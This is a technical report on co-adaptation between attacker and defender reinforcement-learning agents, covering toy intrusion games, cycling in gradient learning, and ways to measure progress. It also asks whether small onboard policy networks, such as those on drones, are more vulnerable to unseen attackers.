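# Co-adaptation between adversarial reinforcement learning agents and its risks for small policy networks

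## Two agents that learn by playing against each other

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that it takes highly rewarded actions more often. Adversarial reinforcement learning puts two agents with opposed rewards in the same environment. Researchers use it to train game-playing agents and to harden systems against attack, because an attacker that keeps improving should, in principle, force the defender to improve too.

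Each agent learns only from games against the other, so each can end up fitted to that opponent rather than to the task. This is called co-adaptation, and it matters most when the defender later meets attackers it never trained against. Many of these agents are small neural networks that run on the processor of a drone or a network device, and it isn't obvious whether their size makes the problem worse.

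### The game

Take a company with four servers. An attacker picks one to break into. A defender picks one to protect, say by watching its traffic closely and cutting suspicious connections. Both choose at the same moment, see some of the consequences, and choose again. (This is a toy version of the intrusion-prevention games on which researchers have trained real agents.)

The usual mathematical description of such a contest is a Markov game, which has five parts:

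- The state is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, such as which servers the attacker already controls and which ones run unpatched software.
- Each agent receives an observation, the part of the state visible to it. The defender gets six readings per server (failed logins, traffic volume and so on), which makes 24 numbers. The attacker sees the machines it has got into and not much else.
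- Each agent has its own set of actions. In this example both sets have four members, one per server.
- A transition rule gives the probability of every possible next state, given the current state and both actions. Protection can fail, so an attack on a protected server might still succeed one time in ten.
- Each agent has a reward, which depends on the state and on both actions.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions. Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), calls the version with partial observations a partially observed stochastic game, but this section uses "Markov game" for both.

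The game is zero-sum if the two rewards always add up to zero. For example, if a break-in costs the company 3 units, the attacker gets +3 and the defender gets −3. Real break-ins aren't exactly zero-sum, because a ransomware gang may do ten times as much damage as it collects in ransom, and the defender spends money on protection that the attacker never receives. Still, the zero-sum case has the simplest theory, and the two agents have no reason to cooperate in it.

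### How each agent learns

An agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions. A policy network is a neural network that implements this rule by taking the agent's observation and returning a probability for each action. In the example, the defender's network takes 24 numbers and returns four probabilities, such as 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the defender picks its action at random according to them. The randomness is useful because an attacker can walk around a defender whose choice it can predict.

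Policy-gradient methods train such a network by playing many games with the current weights, checking which actions turned out better than usual, and nudging the weights to make those actions more likely. For a defender D with weights θ, the direction of the nudge is

$$\nabla_\theta J_D \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,A_D \;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_D \mid o_D)\,\big]$$

Here J_D is the defender's expected total reward, and π_θ(a_D | o_D) is the probability that the network assigns to action a_D after observation o_D. The gradient of its logarithm gives the direction of weight change that raises this probability fastest. The advantage A_D is how much more reward the defender can expect after this action than it gets on average from the same situation. The update makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A second network, the critic, usually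 estimates that average. The critic is used only during training, so it doesn't add to the size of the deployed agent.

The 𝔼 denotes an average over games between the current defender and the current attacker. Every number in the formula comes from games against that one attacker, even though the formula doesn't include the attacker's weights.

### The other agent as part of the environment

Seen from the defender's side, the attacker is one more thing that affects what happens next, like a flaky network cable. The defender's own transition rule, which Murphy writes out for any number of agents, looks like this for two:

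$$T_D(s' \mid s, a_D) \;=\; \sum_{a_A} \pi_A(a_A \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_D, a_A)$$

The probability T_D that protecting a given server leads to state s′ is the average of the true probability T over all possible attacks, weighted by how often the attacker makes each one. The attacker's policy π_A sets those weights, so T_D changes when the attacker learns, even if the servers, the software and T stay the same. An environment is stationary if its rules don't change, so when both agents learn, each faces a non-stationary environment.

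It helps to cut the example down to two servers and a single move. The database is worth 3, the web server is worth 1, and protection always works. The defender's loss, which is also the attacker's gain, is then:

| | Attacker hits the database | Attacker hits the web server |
|---|---|---|
| Defender protects the database | 0 | 1 |
| Defender protects the web server | 3 | 0 |

If the attacker hits the database nine times in ten, the defender loses an average of 0.1 per game by protecting the database and 2.7 by protecting the web server. If the attacker then learns to hit the web server nine times in ten, these losses become 0.9 and 0.3, respectively. Protecting the web server is now the better choice, but the defender's experience from earlier games still favors protecting the database.

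Independent learning is the simplest training scheme. Each agent treats the other as part of the environment, and both run an ordinary single-agent algorithm in parallel.

### What counts as playing well

When the opponent keeps changing, "the best policy" is undefined until we specify which opponent the policy plays against. Game theory offers several ways to do that.

A best response is the policy that scores highest against one fixed opponent. If the defender always protects the database, the attacker's best response is to attack the web server every time, which gains it 1 per game. Freezing one agent makes the environment stationary again for the other, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a best response. Murphy warns, however, that computing one can be hard in general.

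A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. At the equilibrium of the two-server game, the defender protects the database three times in four and the attacker targets it one time in four. The attacker mostly targets the less valuable server, but the defender mostly guards the other one. The attacker can't gain by switching because attacking the database yields 3 × ¼ = 0.75 on average and attacking the web server yields 1 × ¾ = 0.75. The defender likewise loses 0.75 on average whichever server it protects. This 0.75 is the value of the game, the average result that each side can guarantee itself against any opponent. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game has such a value if each side moves once and has finitely many actions.

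Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee, as the amount it loses beyond the value of the game when its opponent plays a best response. A defender that always protects the database loses 1 to the best attacker when it could have lost only 0.75, so its exploitability is 0.25. A defender that flips a fair coin has an exploitability of 0.75, because the best attacker hits the database every time and gains 1.5 on average. The equilibrium defender has an exploitability of zero. Murphy defines exploitability for a pair of policies, as the average of the two sides' shortfalls, but a designer who cares about the defender's reliability needs the defender's shortfall alone. For a trained network, estimates of that shortfall are almost always too low, because nobody can be sure of having found the strongest attacker.

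Self-play is training in which the opponents are current or earlier versions of the learning agents. In chess, a single network can play both sides. Murphy describes swapping the two players' pieces in the input so that the policy always receives the board from the first player's perspective, and he gives AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, as an example. Attack and defence are different tasks, so the company example needs two networks. Tuesday's defender then trains against Tuesday's attacker or a copy of the attacker saved on Monday.

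### What "small" means

The size of a network is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In the plain layered networks common in control, every unit has one weight for each input from the layer before, plus one extra number called a bias. Give the defender's network its 24 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and four outputs, and the count runs:

- first hidden layer: 24 × 64 + 64 = 1,600
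- second hidden layer: 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160
- output layer: 64 × 4 + 4 = 260

That makes 6,020 parameters, or about 24 kilobytes at four bytes each. Widening both hidden layers to 512 units raises the total to 277,508, nearly all of it in the connections between the two hidden layers. From here on, "small policy network" means one roughly in this range, with a few thousand to a few hundred thousand parameters, compared with billions in large language models.

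The 6,020 is not an artificial figure. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) describes a policy for the Crazyflie, a drone that fits in one hand, with 17 inputs, the same two layers of 64 and four outputs, which comes to 5,572. (A drone's network typically puts out four motor commands where the defender's puts out four probabilities. The counting is the same.)

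### Why designers choose small networks

These networks are small mostly because the computers on board are small. Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, put a network of 3,236 parameters (by the same count) on the flight controller of a 1.2-kilogram drone, where about 50 kilobytes of working memory were free for it. According to the documentation for PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, the neural module is roughly 50 kilobytes in size, and many standard board configurations are already close to full.

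The drone's controller receives a new reading of the drone's rotation 650 times a second, so it has about 1.5 milliseconds for each decision. The network of Hegre and colleagues takes 0.093 milliseconds, and the whole control loop takes 0.138 milliseconds. A bigger network could run on a separate, more powerful computer, but sending messages between the two boards would add delay.

The clearest power measurements come from *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026). Each of the forty policies it tested on a cheap class of microcontroller took 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes of memory, 10 to 259 microseconds per decision and at most 3.67 microjoules. The chip drew about a milliwatt, while the embedded graphics processors on some racing drones can draw up to 15 watts. The largest network has two hidden layers of 32 units, which is tiny even by the standard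 above. All forty policies were trained with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards the ones that score well, rather than with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning baselines did badly at these sizes, and none passed the safety check on the quadrotor task. The measurements are therefore good evidence of how much hardware a small network saves, but they don't show that reinforcement learning can produce a good network that small.

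Designers also hope that a small network is easier to inspect, but there is less support for this. Cao and colleagues do give a guarantee for their policies. They simulate many random starting positions and disturbances, retrain whenever a failure occurs, and stop once they can state with 99% confidence that the chance of failure is at most 1%. But this procedure treats the network as a black box, so it doesn't require a small one. Their better argument is that compressing a large network after training can change its actions unpredictably and voids any guarantee established for the original. This is a reason to train at the final size from the start.

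In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology flown by a network of this kind beat three human world-champion pilots in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi, at speeds of up to 100 kilometres an hour. According to *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), the drone's control policy has three hidden layers of 64 units and sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. A network of that size has roughly ten thousand parameters if it takes about two dozen inputs. A separate network, running on a much stronger computer, recognised the racing gates in the camera image.

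The other example, from *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025), is a still smaller policy, with 2,084 parameters, that flew ten different quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. It used less than a tenth of the available computing power even on the weakest of them, and the cheapest costs $49. An earlier adaptive policy by another group has 114,872 parameters, and Eschmann and colleagues could not run it on any of the ten drones without adding hardware. They used reinforcement learning to train 1,000 teacher networks, each about 55 times larger than the small network, and then trained the small one to imitate them all. PX4's documentation still marks its *RAPTOR* module as experimental.

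All the sizes above come from robots, though a security agent on a router or a factory gateway would presumably face similar limits on memory and power. None of those robots trained against an opponent. The Delft drone trained alone in simulation and could not detect other aircraft. In Abu Dhabi's four-drone race, it flew into another team's drone and finished third.

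## What co-adaptation means and how it is measured

The Delft drone's designers chose the situations it trained on, but a defender that trains against a learning attacker gets most of its situations from the attacker. If the attacker never touches the company's fourth server, the defender never learns what an attack on that server looks like in its 24 readings, and its response to one depends on how its training on the other three servers generalizes. The attacker also depends on the defender, because it can only practise on machines that the defender leaves open.

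The probability that training produces a particular game τ, from the starting state to the last move, is

$$P(\tau) \;=\; \rho(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi_D(a_D^t \mid o_D^t)\;\pi_A(a_A^t \mid o_A^t)\;T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_D^t, a_A^t)$$

Here ρ gives the probability of each starting state, and the product runs over all moves t. Both policies appear as factors, so training optimises each policy on a distribution of games that depends partly on the other.

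Co-adaptation occurs when two policies change in response to each other during training and, as a result, each comes to depend on the particular opponent it trained with. Policies can also respond to each other without developing this dependence.

Much of the early work on co-adaptation comes from people who bred programs by mutation and selection and called the process coevolution. Miconi and Channon, in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, define coevolution by its "coupled fitness landscape". A fitness landscape assigns a score to every possible individual, and it is coupled if changes on one side alter the scores on the other. This definition covers mutual response but not dependence.

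### Related ideas

Co-adaptation can arise when each agent's environment changes as the other learns, a condition called non-stationarity. Non-stationarity can also occur without co-adaptation. For example, an office network carries different traffic in August than in December, regardless of what the defender does.

Co-adaptation can lead to an arms race, in which each side's improvement forces the other to improve. The pair then generates its own series of increasingly hard exercises, called an autocurriculum. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025) builds a game around this effect, in which four defenders guard the bottom of a board while an attacker designs units and sends them down the lanes. After 500 games of joint training, the attacker placed a tough unit as a shield in front of a damaging one in 98% of games, and the defenders spread out to cover several lanes in 93%. Defenders trained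 against a random attacker spread out in only 13%, though a random attacker also gives them less reason to. This is decent evidence that mutual pressure produces tactics, but the percentages only measure how often the tactics appear, not whether the same defenders could handle a different attacker.

Lasting improvement isn't guaranteed either. Simione and Nolfi (2019) quote other possible outcomes from the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs: one side may wipe out the other, one may reach an optimum that prevents the other from reaching its own, both may get stuck at a mutual local optimum, or the race may cycle forever.

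Researchers often describe co-adaptation as overfitting to the opponent. In ordinary overfitting, a model fits accidental features of a fixed data set and then does badly on new data from the same source. Collecting more data usually helps, because the data does not change in response to the model. By contrast, a defender that plays more games against its attacker gets more examples of that same attacker's habits, which are partly a response to the defender's own.

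Opponent shaping refers to algorithms in which an agent takes account of how its opponent will learn and steers the opponent's next update to its own advantage. An ordinary policy-gradient update has no term for the opponent's future learning, so two agents that use it still change each other, but only as a side effect.

"Co-adaptation" also has an older meaning, which applies within a single network. Hidden units can come to rely on one another, so that one unit is useful only because another corrects its mistakes. Geoffrey Hinton's group designed dropout to prevent this by switching off a random selection of units at each training step. Those units are all trained on the same objective, whereas the attacker and the defender have opposite ones. Using dropout in the defender's network wouldn't expose it to any new attacks.

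### Some hard cases

A defender that trains against a frozen attacker isn't co-adapting, because the attacker doesn't respond, but it can become just as dependent on its opponent. If the frozen attacker always hits the database in the two-server game, the defender learns to protect the database every time and leaves the web server open. The distinction still matters for monitoring. Because a frozen attacker doesn't change, a rising score against it means that the defender has got better at handling that attacker. When both agents are learning, the opponent changes too, so a rising score isn't reliable evidence of even that much.

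In some schemes, the attacker trains for a day while the defender stays frozen, and then they swap. Although only one learns at a time, each responds to the other over a week, so this counts as co-adaptation if they also become dependent on each other.

Two agents might instead learn together until they reach the equilibrium of the two-server game. The defender learned its strategy by responding to its attacker, but it now loses 0.75 on average to any attacker. Because its average loss doesn't depend on which attacker it faces, this case falls outside the definition of co-adaptation.

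The mutual response can also break down. If the attacker becomes so strong that the defender loses every game by the same margin, no action is better than usual, so every advantage is zero and the defender stops learning. Miconi and Channon call this disengagement. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) describes the same problem in a system where an attacking language model writes tasks and a defending agent attempts each one several times. The attacker can earn a high reward from a task on which every attempt scores equally badly, but the defender learns nothing from it. The system therefore gives more weight to tasks on which the defender's scores vary.

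### Why the training score can't show progress

In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen argued that species that keep evolving don't get any safer from extinction because their enemies evolve too. He illustrated this with the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay where she is. Similarly, when two adversarial agents learn together, a constant success rate doesn't show whether either has improved. If a defender stops half of all attacks on Monday and half on Friday, both agents may have improved by the same amount, but it's equally possible that both got worse or merely changed tactics.

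An extreme case in the two-server game is a defender that always protects the database. Against the equilibrium attacker, it scores exactly as well as the equilibrium defender, but a new attacker could exploit it.

Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) conclude in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* that graphs of score against training time are effectively meaningless for co-adapting agents, because they compare policies from different times on a scale that also changes with time.

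*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) gives an example of co-adaptation between two reinforcement learning agents. The agents move around a 10 × 10 grid, paint the tiles they stand on, and can lock a tile so that the other can't repaint it. Whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins. Each policy network has about 340,000 parameters, which is near the top of the range for a small network. One agent won 73.5% of its games against a randomly moving opponent after 8,000 games of training, but only 21.6% after 12,000. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% the whole time. In another run, with badly scaled inputs, an agent's recent win rate against its partner climbed to between 97% and 100%, but it later won only 12.6% of its games against the random opponent.

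The collapse from 73.5% to 21.6% comes from a single run, and a random player is a strange test because no real attacker behaves like that. Singh describes the end state as a Nash equilibrium between two narrow policies. That can't be right if winning is what counts, because an equilibrium policy in a fair zero-sum game at least breaks even against any opponent, including a random player. The training reward also included bonuses for locking tiles, which don't cancel out between the players, so the agents weren't learning a purely zero-sum game. The training score can still be useful. Across ten later runs, which mixed some random opponents into training, the win rate against the partner had a correlation of 0.47 with the win rate against the random player.

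### Testing against earlier opponents

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a better test while evolving neural networks to control simulated pursuers and evaders. They saved the best individual of each generation on both sides. After the run, they matched each saved pursuer against the saved evaders from its own generation and every earlier one. They drew the results as a triangular grid of shaded cells. For a defender trained by reinforcement learning, this means testing Friday's defender against the attackers saved on Friday and every earlier day.

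If the later policies are better, they beat old opponents by more than recent ones, and the shading changes smoothly across the grid. If the two sides repeat the same strategies at regular intervals, diagonal bands should appear, because a policy beats the last few opponents but loses to some older ones.

Grids from real experiments are harder to interpret. Cartlidge and Bullock bred two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players for 256 generations. With a simple genetic encoding, the populations completed a cycle about every 40 generations, and the grid showed the expected bands. When the cycles were irregular, the grid looked like tartan, as did the grids of populations that drifted at random. Of the 22 published grids they found, 8 showed smooth progress, 10 were tartan, 4 showed no progress, and none had regular bands. Smooth shading is therefore useful evidence of progress, but we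 can't tell from a tartan pattern whether the policies are cycling or drifting.

Even perfectly smooth shading only means that a policy beats the past opponents of its own run. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, argues that "better" has no meaning until one names a set of opponents. Imagine an agent A that beats everyone except Z, while Z loses to everyone except A. Z wins the direct match, but hardly anyone would call it the stronger player. Miconi's three kinds of progress differ only in this set of opponents:

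| Progress | The newer policy does better than older ones against | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Local | its current opponents | Games against attackers from the latest stage of training |
| Historical | the earlier opponents of its own run | Cliff and Miller's grid |
| Global | all possible opponents | Only estimates, mainly from games against attackers from other runs |

Training directly rewards local progress, but a designer wants global progress. Miconi describes an experiment by Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano in which even historical progress didn't lead to global progress. They bred predators and prey in two ways, selecting them either against the other side's current champion alone or against its earlier champions as well. The second method produced individuals that were clearly better at beating their own ancestors, but in some settings they lost to individuals bred by the first method.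 Miconi attributes this to the growing collection of permanent opponents, which makes the challenges less varied, so that selection increasingly works towards a fixed target.

### Testing against strangers

Cross-play means testing a policy against opponents from other training runs. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) quantified it with a measure called joint-policy correlation. They repeated the same experiment several times, changing only the random seed. Each run produced a player 1 and a player 2. Every player 1 then played 100 games with every player 2, and the researchers recorded each pair's average combined score in a grid with one row and one column per run.

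The cells on the diagonal belong to pairs that trained together, and all the others belong to strangers. If D̄ is the average of the diagonal cells and Ō the average of the others, the proportional loss is

$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}$$

The main test was laser tag, in which two players move around a grid, see only the area near them, and score a point by hitting the other player twice with a beam of light. On the smallest map, pairs that had trained together scored 30.44. Pairs drawn from separate training runs, which differed only in their random seed, scored 20.03, a loss of (30.44 − 20.03) / 30.44, or 34.2%.

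| Game | Training partners | Strangers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 60.7% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(For the middle map, Lanctot and colleagues print a loss of 62.5%, which doesn't match their own averages.)

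They attribute the larger losses on the larger maps to the players seeing a smaller share of what is going on. Presumably a player then has to guess more about what its opponent is doing, and it has learned to guess from the habits of only one opponent.

There was almost no gap in the other two games, gathering and pathfind. Players in gathering collect apples, and players in pathfind each get a point when both have reached their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these games don't require coordination, so each policy is independent of the other. If that's right, co-adaptation needs a task in which the best action depends on what the other agent does, as it does in attack and defence.

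A tag gives one player a point and takes none from the other, so a high combined score means that the players tag each other often. The 34.2% reflects fewer tags between players that didn't train together. This shows that the policies depend on their partners, but it isn't evidence that any player got worse at dodging.

The measure doesn't work in a strictly zero-sum game, because the two scores always add up to zero, which makes every cell of the grid zero. Recording only the defender's score fixes this. Lanctot and colleagues give a general version that records each player's score separately, and they recommend reporting all the losses side by side, since one player's loss may be larger than another's.

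A one-sided grid can be misleading in its own way, as the two-server game shows. Suppose the first run produces a defender that always protects the database, and the second produces one that always protects the web server. If training stops when both defenders have just caught up with their attackers, the first attacker is hitting the database and the second is hitting the web server. Neither defender loses anything to its own attacker, but against the other's attacker the first defender loses 1 and the second loses 3, an average of 2.

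If training runs slightly longer, until both attackers have switched to the unprotected server, the defenders lose 1 and 3 to their own attackers and nothing to each other's. The gap has gone from 2 to −2, although neither defender has changed and their exploitability is 0.25 and 2.25 in both cases. This happens because a defender is best adapted to its training partner, which is also the attacker best adapted to that defender. In attack and defence games, averaging over attackers saved at many points of each run is therefore safer than relying on the final ones.

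An average score against opponents from other runs can also hide a weakness against one of them. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) matched 40 predator robots against 40 prey robots in simulation, each the best from its own run. An evolution strategy trained their controllers, which had only about 5,000 parameters. One predator was effective against most prey, but a prey from a different run moved back and forth in a way that made the predator spin harmlessly in place. A re-attack test searches for such opponents directly by freezing the defender and training a new attacker against it.

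### The worry about small networks

The worry about small policy networks combines these effects of training with a claim about size. It has four premises:

1. Training fits each policy to its current opponent.
2. This leaves weaknesses that a new attacker can find.
3. A small network has less room to cover many opponents, and it relearns forgotten ones less well.
4. So a small network is at greater risk than a large one.

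The fourth follows from the other three, but it has its own number because researchers can test it directly by training networks of different sizes in the same contest.

The laser-tag and tile-painting results support premise 1, and both come from small networks. The main layers of the laser-tag players had only 32 units. But neither experiment compared network sizes, so large networks could become just as dependent on their partners.

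Premise 3 is open to doubt because a small network also has less room to memorise the quirks of one particular opponent, which might push it towards cruder rules that work against many opponents. The argument also does not account for the size of the attacker's network. A defender may have to fit into 50 kilobytes on a flight controller, while an attacker can train a network of any size on rented servers.

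## Why mutual learning can go in circles

Premise 1 describes how training affects two opponents of any size, and its simplest case doesn't involve a network. Two agents that each adjust a single number can cycle forever, even if both follow their own reward exactly.

### Two agents with one number each

In matching pennies, an attacker and a defender each show one side of a coin. The attacker wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ, and the defender gets the opposite. The company's version has two equally valuable servers. If the attacker plays "heads", it hits server 1, and if the defender plays "heads", it leaves server 1 open, so an attack succeeds when their choices match.

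Let p be the attacker's probability of heads and q the defender's. Each side's bias towards heads is its probability of heads minus its probability of tails, which gives x = 2p − 1 for the attacker and y = 2q − 1 for the defender. A bias of 1 means always heads, −1 means always tails, and 0 is a fair coin. The attacker's expected reward is the probability of a match minus the probability of a mismatch:

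$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)-p(1-q)-(1-p)q \;=\; (2p-1)(2q-1) \;=\; xy$$

The defender's expected reward is −xy. At the equilibrium, both sides choose by flipping a fair coin (x = y = 0), and the value of the game is 0. The best attacker against a defender with bias y gains |y|, so |y| is the defender's exploitability.

Now let both sides learn by gradient steps of size h. The attacker's reward changes at the rate y as x increases, and the defender's changes at the rate −x as y increases. If both move at the same moment, the updates are

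$$x_{t+1}=x_t+h\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-h\,x_t$$

Suppose the attacker favours heads and the defender plays heads and tails equally often. The defender moves towards tails to avoid matches, and the attacker follows. The defender then moves towards heads, the attacker follows again, and they are back where they began.

They don't return to quite the same place, though. Squaring both updates and adding them makes the mixed terms cancel and leaves

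$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+h^2)\,(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of 1 + h² at every step, because each step follows a tangent to a circle around the equilibrium and so ends outside that circle.

With h = 0.1, each step turns the pair by about 5.7 degrees, so a full turn takes about 63 steps. The distance grows by 37% per turn. Starting from 0.1, it reaches 1 after ln 100 / ln 1.01 ≈ 463 steps. A bias can't exceed 1, and if we cap it there, each side keeps swinging between always heads and always tails. Smaller steps only delay this. With h = 0.01, the distance takes about 46,000 steps to reach 1. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) gives the general result that simultaneous steps diverge at every step size in bilinear games, where the payoff is linear in each side's numbers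 when the other's are fixed.

The training score doesn't help detect any of this. The attacker's average reward xy passes through zero four times per cycle. Two of those times, the defender is playing a fair coin and no attacker can exploit it. The other two times, the attacker is playing a fair coin and the defender is at its most biased, so a new attacker could do the most damage.

### Taking turns, and taking averages

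The result changes if the two sides take turns, so that the defender responds to the attacker's new bias:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+h\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-h\,x_{t+1}$$

Substituting these updates into x² + y² + hxy shows that this quantity never changes, so the pair stays on a slightly tilted ellipse. With h = 0.1 and a start at x = 0.1 and y = 0, the distance from the equilibrium stays between 0.098 and 0.103, and a full turn still takes about 63 rounds. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that, for the payoff xy, simultaneous steps diverge geometrically, while alternating steps stay bounded but don't converge. It uses this payoff as a simplified model of image generators that learn by competing with a network that detects fakes.

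The average over all rounds does much better than the latest policy. The attacker's bias changes by hy in every round, so adding up t rounds gives the defender's average bias:

$$\bar y=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}y_s=\frac{x_t-x_0}{h\,t}$$

The numerator stays below about 0.2 because the ellipse is bounded. After 1,000 rounds, the defender's average bias is at most 0.002, although its current bias may still be 0.1. The average's error shrinks in proportion to 1/t. *On the $O(1/T)$ Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a rate of this order for larger bilinear games that have an equilibrium where both sides use all their options.

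When both agents update simultaneously, even the average bias eventually diverges if nothing limits the biases, but this takes many steps. At step 463, when the latest defender may be completely predictable, the average bias is still below 0.03.

In a one-move game, a designer can reproduce the average behaviour by saving many versions of the defender and drawing one at random for each game. Averaging the saved networks' weights doesn't generally produce that behaviour. Storing many versions is awkward on small hardware, because a flight controller with 50 kilobytes of free working memory, for example, could hold only two copies of the 6,020-parameter defender.

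Changing how the agents update can prevent circling. *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (2022) uses matching pennies as its example of failure and adds a term from the previous step to each update, which pulls the pair back towards the centre.

This example has only two parameters, one per agent, so cycling doesn't require a large network. Small size doesn't cause the cycling here either, because each agent can represent the equilibrium exactly by setting its parameter to zero. Both agents start close to the equilibrium but miss it because of how they update, and adding parameters wouldn't change that.

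### When no strategy is on top

Strategies are non-transitive when A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the opponent plays rock, the agent learns paper, the opponent then learns scissors, and the agent learns rock. Each change is an improvement against the current opponent, but the third brings back rock, the strategy the cycle started with.

Non-transitive games can be hard to learn even when their strategies are simple to write down. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from piles. *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm* (2026) classes Nim as non-transitive and cites Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew's finding that it was difficult for coevolution despite its simple encoding.

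Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, looked for cycles in reinforcement learning. Their agents played ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors per game and could remember the last three. They learned with PPO, a common policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can change the policy. The researchers saved a version after each of 100 updates, over 12,800 games of training, and then played 30 games between every pair of versions. They compared several ways of choosing the training opponent:

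| Training opponent | Result |
|---|---|
| The newest version only (naive self-play) | Beats the version just before it, but goes back and forth between beating and losing to the others |
| Any earlier version, drawn at random | Beats most earlier versions |
| Any version from the newer half | Beats most of that half, but loses to versions just outside it |
| Any earlier version, with recent ones more likely | Cycles again |

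In the newer-half result, the policy was clearly fitted to its opponents, since the learner became vulnerable to a version as soon as that version dropped out of training. The last row is more surprising, because those agents could still meet every earlier version, yet favouring recent opponents was apparently enough to bring the cycles back.

PSRO, the method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced in their laser-tag paper, chooses a mixture of earlier policies by solving for an equilibrium among them and then trains against that mixture. It did better than naive self-play but showed some forgetting. Versions after the 37th lost to versions 20 to 26, increasingly so as training went on.

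These comparisons come from one training run per method, although Hernandez and colleagues describe the behaviour as typical of many runs. In separate tests, they found that naive self-play cycled both with a plain layered network and with one that has an internal memory, but they did not vary network size.

Hernandez and colleagues also compared the full sets of saved versions from each method, with each side using its best mixture. Naive self-play did at least as well as the other methods. They suggest that it quickly runs through rock, paper and scissors, and that a mixture of these three can reproduce almost any policy in the game. As in matching pennies, a cycling agent may visit all the policies that a good mixed strategy needs while its latest version remains easy to beat.

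### Cycling in an intrusion game

Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive by design, but attack and defence might not be. In *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, Hammar and Stadler (2020) trained both an attacker and a defender in a game much like the company example. The game has four nodes, which are the attacker's computer, two intermediate machines and a target that holds the data. Each machine has a defence value from 0 to 9 against each of four types of attack, and a detection value on the same scale.

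In each round, the attacker either scans a machine, which reveals its defences, or strengthens one type of attack on it by 1. If the attack exceeds the matching defence, the attacker takes over the machine and can see its neighbours. If the attack falls short, the defender detects it with a probability of one tenth of the machine's detection value, so a value of 3 gives a 30% chance. The defender raises one defence or detection value by 1 per round, but it can't observe the progress of an attack and has to guess where the increase will matter. The attacker wins by taking over the target, and the defender wins by detecting the attacker. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1, so the game is zero-sum.

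Their networks have two layers, shared between the policy and the critic, and 128 hidden neurons. If each layer has 128 neurons and the network takes a few dozen inputs, it has roughly 20,000 parameters, which is small by this report's convention. Hammar and Stadler propose a method that uses PPO and splits each decision in two. One network picks a machine and another picks what to do there, so the agent chooses among four options and then five instead of among twenty at once. They compared it with ordinary PPO and with REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method.

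Each side first trained against an opponent that followed a fixed rule. The fixed defender always raised the lowest defence value, and the fixed attacker always built up its strongest attack. Training ran for 10,000 iterations of 2,000 game rounds each, with five random seeds. The attacker's win rate levelled off after about 500 iterations. The defender's results also settled quickly, though they varied more between runs. The proposed method beat both alternatives in every scenario.

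The resulting policies were mostly deterministic. The attacker scanned a neighbouring machine, used the weakness it found, scanned the target and attacked it. The defender hardened the target, patched weak points and strengthened whatever the predictable attacker was likely to attack next. This defender does well against that attacker, but an attacker that learned its patterns could get around it.

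Then both sides learned at once, each updating after every iteration. The result depended on the defences at the start:

| Scenario | Defences at the start | Result with the proposed method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong, with one weak point on each machine | Settles after about 1,000 iterations |
| 2 | Strong, with a weak point on only one of the intermediate machines | Settles after about 1,000 iterations |
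| 3 | Weak on every machine | Win rate oscillates, with growing swings |

Policies trained this way were no longer deterministic. They gave several actions a substantial probability in a given situation, as one would expect from matching pennies, where the equilibrium strategy is to flip a fair coin.

Hammar and Stadler interpret the swings in scenario 3 as each agent overfitting to its opponent's latest change. The growing swings resemble the spiral that simultaneous steps produce, and their agents did update simultaneously. But the paper plots only the attacker's win rate against its training partner, which shows that neither side has settled but not whether the policies return to old strategies. Showing that would require testing late policies against early ones, as in Cliff and Miller's grid.

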